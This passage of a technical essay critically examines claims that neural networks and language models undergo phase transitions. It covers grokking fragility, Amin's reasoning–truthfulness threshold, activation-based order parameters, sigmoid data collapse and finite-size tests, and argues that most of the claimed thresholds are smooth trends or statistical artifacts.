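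Lowering the death rate instead of raising it makes the same model resemble what Zhao and colleagues found. As the rate falls past 0.111, a second stable state suddenly appears at a density of one half, and then more and more starting points lead to it. By this analogy, the minimum capacity is a better candidate for a discontinuity than the larger size at which most runs succeed, which has no special status.

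The variance across seeds can't show whether a phase transition is genuine. If successful runs score $s$, failed runs score zero and the success rate is $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)s^2$. It peaks at $s^2/4$ when $p$ passes one half, whatever the network's size. If the variance is multiplied by network size, its peak grows in proportion to size, as it would at a first-order transition. A researcher who relies on this standard test could therefore mistake two solutions reached by chance for a phase transition.

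The range over which both clusters occur is more informative. *Finite size scaling of the balls in boxes model* states that, for first-order transitions in a simple statistical model, the range of the control parameter in which two peaks coexist shrinks in inverse proportion to the system's size. In networks, the size variable could be width at fixed depth, and the control parameter could be the share of relevant training data. At each width, one would measure how much this share must increase to raise the success rate from 10 to 90 percent. If the increase kept shrinking toward zero as width grew while the clusters stayed apart, training would have a definite threshold in wide networks, as at a first-order transition. If it leveled off, the split would be due to chance in which solution training reaches. Zhao and colleagues' addition and counting experiments vary only network size, and the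 Qwen2.5 experiment has only two sizes, trained for different lengths, so neither can distinguish the two cases.

Chance could produce a smooth rise if, as Baherwani and colleagues suggest, each attention head searches for the right pattern independently. If each head finds it with probability $r$, then at least one of $H$ heads finds it with probability $1-(1-r)^H$. For $r = 0.1$, this is 10 percent with one head, 34 percent with four and 72 percent with twelve. When $r$ is small, going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 22 times as many heads however difficult the pattern is, so harder tasks would shift the curve toward wider networks without sharpening it.

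Very small disturbances can decide whether a training run succeeds. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with only 11,856 parameters on modular arithmetic and counted a run as successful if it reached 70 percent accuracy on unseen examples. Ootani then repeated runs with the same data, starting parameters and order of examples, changing only the number of processor threads. This changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. The outcome flipped in 49 of 300 cases, but the overall success rate did not detectably change. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor flipped the outcome in 19 of 100 cases.

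These flips fit the idea of two solutions reached by chance. They don't exclude a first-order transition, because small disturbances can also decide which phase a system enters when two are equally favored. (The seeds in Bi and colleagues' study of grokking formed a single peak, but they measured activations, not success on a test.)

Ootani's network trains quickly, so it would be a good starting point for the test with several widths. On sums of products modulo 10, it succeeded in none of 5 runs when it trained on 10 percent of the possible inputs, in 4 of 10 at 20 percent and in all 10 at 30 percent, so the range to measure is already known at one size. A typical run took 67 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that speed, 200 seeds at each of eight data shares would take about 30 hours for that network, and somewhat longer for each wider one.

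## Claims of a threshold in model size

Most claims that a model's organization changes abruptly at a certain size rely on already released models, usually with one training run per size. The broadest such claim, in Amin's *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026), covers 63 base models (language models not further trained as chatbots) from 16 families. Amin concludes that reasoning and truthfulness compete in small models and reinforce each other in large ones, with the switch at 3.5 billion parameters in the Pythia family.

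### What a change of sign means

Amin measures reasoning by HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. The truthfulness score comes from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The order parameter is the local coupling,

$$\gamma_{12} = \frac{\Delta\,\text{TruthfulQA}}{\Delta\,\text{HellaSwag}},$$

where both changes are between consecutive model sizes in one family. If it is negative, the larger model reasons better but answers less truthfully.

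Amin writes that the change of sign "is not gradual", but the law proposed for it is

$$\gamma_{12}(N) = \gamma_0 \log_{10}(N/N_c),$$

where $\gamma_0$ and the critical size $N_c$ depend on the family. This is a straight line in the logarithm of $N$. It passes through zero at $N_c$ with the same slope on both sides, so it has neither a jump nor a kink like the one in the random graph.

The law also determines how the truthfulness score itself behaves. Suppose the reasoning score rises by $g$ points with every tenfold increase in size. Adding up the changes gives

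$$T(N) = T_{\min} + \frac{\gamma_0\, g}{2}\,\big(\log_{10}(N/N_c)\big)^2,$$

which is a parabola with its lowest point at $N_c$. The "critical scale" is simply the size at which truthfulness stops falling and starts to rise. A ball thrown upward also changes direction at the top of its flight, and its motion is smooth throughout.

The minimum of a parabola is hard to locate because the curve is nearly flat there. With $\gamma_0 = 0.5$ and $g = 20$, truthfulness varies by less than half a point within a factor of two of $N_c$. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a score near 25 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Amin's 95 percent interval for $N_c$ in Pythia is therefore wide, from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion, so the interval is consistent with the sign never changing within the family.

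Amin reports a correlation of −0.989 between the reasoning and truthfulness scores, described in the abstract as the correlation below the critical size. But it covers all eight Pythia models, including the two above 3.5 billion parameters. A strong reversal in those two would have weakened it. If reasoning rose in seven equal steps, and truthfulness fell for five of them and then recovered at the same rate, the correlation would be only −0.80. Smaller gains in reasoning among the largest models would bring it closer to −1, so a slight upturn in truthfulness remains possible. Amin's permutation test ($p = 4\times10^{-5}$) shows that the scores are related, but it doesn't test for a threshold.

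The best evidence for a reversal comes from the other families. Amin reports coupling that is negative at small sizes and positive at large ones in 14 families, and acknowledges that earlier researchers found a U-shaped relationship between size and truthfulness. That pattern is probably real, but the estimated thresholds range from 0.12 billion parameters for OPT, the size of its smallest model, to 7 billion for Falcon, which has only three models in the sample.

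Two families, Phi and Qwen3, show no change of sign. Amin takes this to mean that carefully selected training data moved the threshold below the size of their smallest models. This explanation makes the claim hard to refute. Amin says that a family of at least five models between 0.1 and 10 billion parameters with no change of sign would weaken the claim, but the same explanation could apply to that family.

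OLMo is weaker confirmation than Amin suggests. From the 1-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion-parameter model, HellaSwag rose by 13.9 points while TruthfulQA stayed at 31.1 percent, so the coupling was exactly zero. Two models yield only one value of the coupling, which can't show a change of sign. Amin also used OLMo's scores to calibrate the boundary, so the fact that OLMo falls on it isn't independent confirmation.

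The positive correlations at large sizes may reflect differences between model families. Amin reports a correlation above 0.78 for models with more than 7 billion parameters from the Llama, Falcon and OPT families, and contrasts it with the negative correlation within Pythia. But a developer with better data may get higher scores on both tests, regardless of how the scores change with size within a family. Amin checked for this by subtracting each family's average from the scores of models in the cooperative phase, and the correlation rose from 0.71 to 0.82. However, Amin had assigned models to that phase because their local coupling was above 0.1, which largely guaranteed a positive correlation within families.

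Amin's companion paper, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), reports another transition between 30 and 72 billion parameters in five open families. Models of that size are already close to the maximum on HellaSwag, so the denominator of the coupling is small. If HellaSwag rises one point and TruthfulQA moves 1.5 points by chance, the coupling is plus or minus 1.5. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.72 between coding and science scores for 34 recent models from ten laboratories, but that correlation doesn't take model size into account.

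### Dividing the scores by width

Amin found that dividing both scores by the model's width reverses the anticorrelation. In Pythia the correlation goes from −0.989 to +0.963, and four other model families show similar reversals. Amin infers that narrow models have too little room in their output layer to express both abilities.

Arithmetic alone can produce this reversal. The largest Pythia model is ten times as wide as the smallest. Suppose reasoning rises from 30 to 65 percent from the smallest model to the largest, while truthfulness falls from 25 to 20. Dividing the small model's scores by 1 and the large model's by 10 makes both fall, reasoning from 30 to 6.5 and truthfulness from 25 to 2. Amin acknowledges that dividing bounded scores by a shared, growing number can create a spurious positive correlation, and cites measurements inside the models as independent support.

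Multiplying a quantity by a smooth positive function of model size can't remove a jump, but it can move or eliminate a turning point. A threshold that depends on whether the scores are divided by width is therefore a poor candidate for a phase transition.

### Evidence from inside the models

Amin reports that 38 of 40 models have no attention heads in which reasoning and truthfulness compete. According to the paper's appendix, the measurement compares whole layers rather than individual heads. Amin ran 16 reasoning prompts and 16 truthfulness prompts through each model and computed the cosine similarity of their activations. A layer counts as competing only if the similarity is below −0.5 for more than half of the 256 pairs of prompts. Activations for different texts are usually similar. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the similarity was 0.96 in early layers and 0.81 in the last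 one, so almost any model would show no competition on this test. Models on both sides of the claimed threshold show none, so the result gives no sign of an internal reorganization there.

Amin therefore places the conflict in the output layer. At 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, this layer raises the similarity by 0.15. At 1 billion, it lowers the similarity from 0.725 to 0.639, and a wider output layer brings it up to 0.805. This drop occurs in only one model, which has an unusual shape. Amin replies that three other models near 1 billion parameters also have couplings close to or below zero. But those couplings come from benchmark scores, so they can't show that the output layer behaves the same way in other families.

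The internal and behavioral thresholds also differ. In the layer analysis, Pythia's transition falls between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, which places the 2.8-billion-parameter model above it. In the benchmark scores, the transition falls at 3.5 billion, with a lower limit of 2.9 billion.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "coupling", which Amin uses for a ratio of score changes, a correlation across models and the similarity of activations. Amin reports 0.876 for the 13-billion-parameter OPT model both as an internal similarity and as a point on the coupling curve. Amin also argues that better training shifts the threshold, partly by comparing internal similarities such as 0.871 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. But in OPT these similarities are positive even in the smallest model, so they have no zero crossing for training to shift.

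### The prediction for Llama-2

Amin's most impressive result is a forecast of the benchmark scores of three Llama-2 models. A program searched for a simple differential equation describing how five benchmark scores change with the logarithm of model size. The equation reproduced the Pythia scores with an average error of 2.6 percent. It then predicted the scores of the Llama-2 models, which come from another developer, with an average error of 5.6 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for a quadratic polynomial.

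This is some evidence that benchmark scores improve in similar ways across families, though the paper is inconsistent about how the forecast was made. According to the main text, the equation came from Pythia alone, but a figure caption describes a truthfulness fit to Pythia and Llama-1 together. Llama-1 is the direct predecessor of Llama-2, so including it would make the forecast much easier.

In either case, the forecast doesn't test the threshold, because the three Llama-2 models have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all above Pythia's claimed critical size. The successful fit to Pythia even counts against a discontinuity. Amin describes the equation as effectively linear with constant coefficients, and such equations have smooth solutions. If one such equation describes all eight Pythia models, there is no need to assume a jump to explain their scores.

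Amin also fitted the equation separately to models below and above the threshold, and the coefficient linking reasoning to truthfulness rose from 0.12 to 0.75. The two parts of a curved trend will usually give different coefficients, wherever the split is. A sharp change at 3.5 billion parameters would be more convincing if splitting the models there fitted the data much better than splitting them at other sizes.

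### Two models and a change of phase

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) looks for a transition in models' activations instead of their scores. Anderson had two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, write out their reasoning on problems in law, science, mathematics and programming, and recorded the last layer's activations at each token. One order parameter is the number of independent directions needed to account for 95 percent of the variance in these activations. For legal problems, this number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger, a drop Anderson calls crystallization. For science problems, it hardly changed, from 237 to 235.

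Measurements at two sizes can't show whether the change was abrupt. If the number of directions shrank smoothly in proportion to $N^{-0.28}$, it would also fall from 501 to 274 over this range, passing through about 370 at 24 billion parameters. Anderson acknowledges that the data can't distinguish a sharp transition from smooth compression. The models also come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so they may differ in more than size. Anderson analyzed more than 25,000 pieces of reasoning, but these are repeated measurements of two models, so they don't show how much the results would differ with another training run.

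The contrast between law and mathematics is the strongest evidence that something specific to legal problems changed. On law, the activation paths became much more alike, with average alignment rising from 0.72 in the smaller model to 0.94 in the larger one. Alignment on mathematics stayed about the same, but it was already about 0.95 in the smaller model, so it had little room to rise.

Some of the numbers need checking before they are interpreted. The value 501 appears for law in the smaller model and for mathematics in both. Those three cases also share a ratio of 9.82 between the number of directions across all problems and the number within a typical solution. This exact agreement across different datasets and models suggests a ceiling in the calculation or a copied result. The discussion section also gives a different ratio for law in the smaller model, about 1.1, which would make the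 fall to 0.98 in the larger model negligible rather than tenfold.

The headline measure, the overall number of directions, also has little to do with the reasoning. Anderson computes it from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the fall from 501 to 274 reflects how the model represents the questions.

### Different families on one size axis

In physics, an experimenter usually varies one quantity, such as temperature, and holds the rest fixed. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists this among the differences between physical phase transitions and jumps in the performance of language models. Isolating the effect of size is even harder when a plot combines several model families, because larger models may also differ in data, architecture and fine-tuning. In Amin's results, for example, the thresholds vary 60-fold between families.

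Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *Latent Object Permanence*, use five models of different origin, with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, and one model at each size. They do at least separate the control parameter from the size variable. The control parameter is depth, the fraction $\gamma$ of the layers that a text has passed through, and the size variable is the parameter count $N$. Their order parameter is

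$$\Omega(h) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i |h_i|}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}},$$

where $h$ is a list of $d$ activations. $\Omega$ is zero if all the activations have the same magnitude and close to one if a single activation dominates. Alpay and Kilictas interpret a high value as a sign that the model has formed stable internal "objects".

They propose that the average of $\Omega$ follows the standard finite-size form,

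$$m(\gamma; N) \approx N^{-\beta/\nu}\,F\big((\gamma-\gamma_c)\,N^{1/\nu}\big),$$

with positive exponents and a critical depth $\gamma_c$ of about 0.42. They state this law as a hypothesis and don't fit it. They give no values for the exponents and show no data collapse. Their appendix does list $\Omega$ for every layer, however, which allows a simple check:

| Model | Layers | $\Omega$ at a depth of about 0.42 | Largest change between neighboring layers | Depth just after that change |
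|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 28 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.54 and 0.93 (tie) |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 26 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 32 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Fimbulvetr, 11B | 48 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| MiroThinker, 30B | 48 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

At the critical depth, $F$ has the same value for every size, so the law requires $\Omega$ to fall as $N$ grows. In the data it mostly rises, from 0.52 in the smallest model to 0.90 in the largest. The values just before the jump also rise, from 0.63 in the 11-billion-parameter model to 0.69 in the 30-billion-parameter model. The law as written therefore has the wrong sign for these models.

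The jumps in the two largest models are the best evidence in the paper. Each is about twice as large as any other change between neighboring layers in the same model. But both models have 48 layers and both jumps come at layer 20, so we can't tell from the data whether the jump occurs at a fixed fraction of depth or at a fixed layer number. The other three models have their largest changes elsewhere. Llama 3 has no comparable jump, yet its $\Omega$ reaches 0.88 by the last layer, well above Alpay and Kilictas's cut-off of 0.75.

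The difference between the two largest models and the rest may not be due to size. MiroThinker is specialized for reasoning, and Fimbulvetr descends from SOLAR, whose developers enlarged a smaller model by duplicating some of its layers. Either difference could produce a step between 8 and 11 billion parameters on a plot against size.

The order parameter is also very sensitive to outliers. In a list of 4,096 activations that otherwise follow a bell curve, a single activation 160 times the standard deviation gives an $\Omega$ of 0.69, and one at 600 times gives 0.90. Trained transformers often have a few such activations. A jump in $\Omega$ could therefore come from one layer writing a very large number into one position, which would be a real change between layers but not the formation of objects.

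### Why fitted sigmoids always collapse

*Phase-Transitional Scaling* (2025) does show a data collapse. It describes twelve abilities of language models by S-shaped curves,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-T)}},$$

where $T$ is the midpoint and $k$ the steepness. The sigmoid did better in 47 of 48 comparisons, and after rescaling, a single curve accounted for 94 percent of the variance across different architectures.

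This collapse is almost guaranteed. Every sigmoid with midpoint $T$ and steepness $k$ becomes the same curve, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, when plotted against $u = k(x-T)$. If each curve gets its own fitted $T$ and $k$, the rescaled data deviate from the common curve only as much as the original data deviated from their fitted sigmoids. The 94 percent therefore measures how well sigmoids fit the data, which the 47 comparisons had already tested.

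A collapse in finite-size scaling is much more demanding because the steepness must grow as $n^a$, with the same exponent $a$ for all sizes. Suppose models of sizes 10, 100 and 1,000 have curves with a steepness of 1, 7 and 2. The three curves coincide perfectly when each is rescaled by its own steepness, but rescaling by a positive power of $n$ can't make them coincide, so a physicist would see no sign of a transition.

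The study attributes steepness to training dynamics, which account for 76 percent of its variation, and the midpoint to data complexity, which accounts for 89 percent. It does not predict steepness from size. If networks of every size had the same steepness under the same training conditions, the change would be a crossover. Size could still affect steepness through training dynamics, but showing this would require measuring $k$ at several sizes with the training conditions held constant.

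Its most useful result is that sigmoids predicted new data four times as accurately as power laws. That matters for forecasting, but a power law is a weak baseline for a score that can't exceed 100 percent.

Lubana and colleagues had much less freedom in their percolation experiment, because they had predicted the exponent for the rescaling in advance.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies into web text and found that the critical share of fact-rich data follows a power law in model size. Their design separates the control parameter, the share of fact-rich data, from model size. But the power law describes only how the threshold shifts, not whether learning sets in over a narrower range of shares as models grow.

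### A transition that fades in larger networks

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, come closer to a finite-size test. They trained three-layer networks of different sizes to recognize handwritten digits. At each stage of training, they built a graph linking pairs of neurons with strongly correlated activities. Training time is the control parameter, the number of neurons $M$ is the size variable, and the order parameters include the size of the largest cluster and the overall strength of the correlations.

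Liu and Wang claim two transitions. The later one separates networks that converge from those that don't, and its position depends on $M$ and on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. For a given ratio, the boundary is a minimum network size. They call the change first-order because their convergence measure shifts abruptly there. But the measure is the logarithm of a ratio with the average loss in the numerator, so it keeps falling as the loss approaches zero and exaggerates the difference between good and nearly perfect networks. They also note that some slow runs would converge with more training, so part of the boundary depends on their limit of 200,000 steps.

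The earlier transition comes after about 100 steps. Correlations spread rapidly through the network, a large cluster forms, and the susceptibility jumps. In small networks, many of the links between neurons later disappear. Liu and Wang identify the transition as continuous, like the one in a random graph. In support of this interpretation, several measures of the graph peak at nearly the same time, and the peak remains when they raise the cut-off for linking two neurons above 0.5.

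The reported exponents don't fit that identification well. At the transition, the largest cluster grows in proportion to $M$, so its share of the neurons stays constant. In a random graph at its threshold, the largest cluster grows only as $n^{2/3}$, so its share shrinks. A constant share would better fit a graph already past its threshold. Liu and Wang also report that the norm of the correlation matrix, the square root of the sum of all squared correlations, grows as $M^{3/2}$. Since there are $M^2$ correlations and none can exceed 1, this norm cannot exceed $M$. The reported growth can hold only over a limited range of sizes, unless the figure refers to the square of the norm.

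The dependence on size is an even more serious problem for the claim. Liu and Wang report that the transition gradually weakens as networks get larger, and conclude that it results from the limited number of neurons. A change that fades as the system grows fails the first finite-size test and is, by physicists' definitions, a finite-size effect, however clear it looks in a small network.

The initial spread of correlations might still qualify as a phase transition. Large networks keep most of their correlations until the end of training, so the peak may fade only because the later decline disappears. The initial spread could remain, or even become sharper, in larger networks. Testing this would require plotting the largest cluster's share of the neurons against training time for each network size, using only the steps before the peak.
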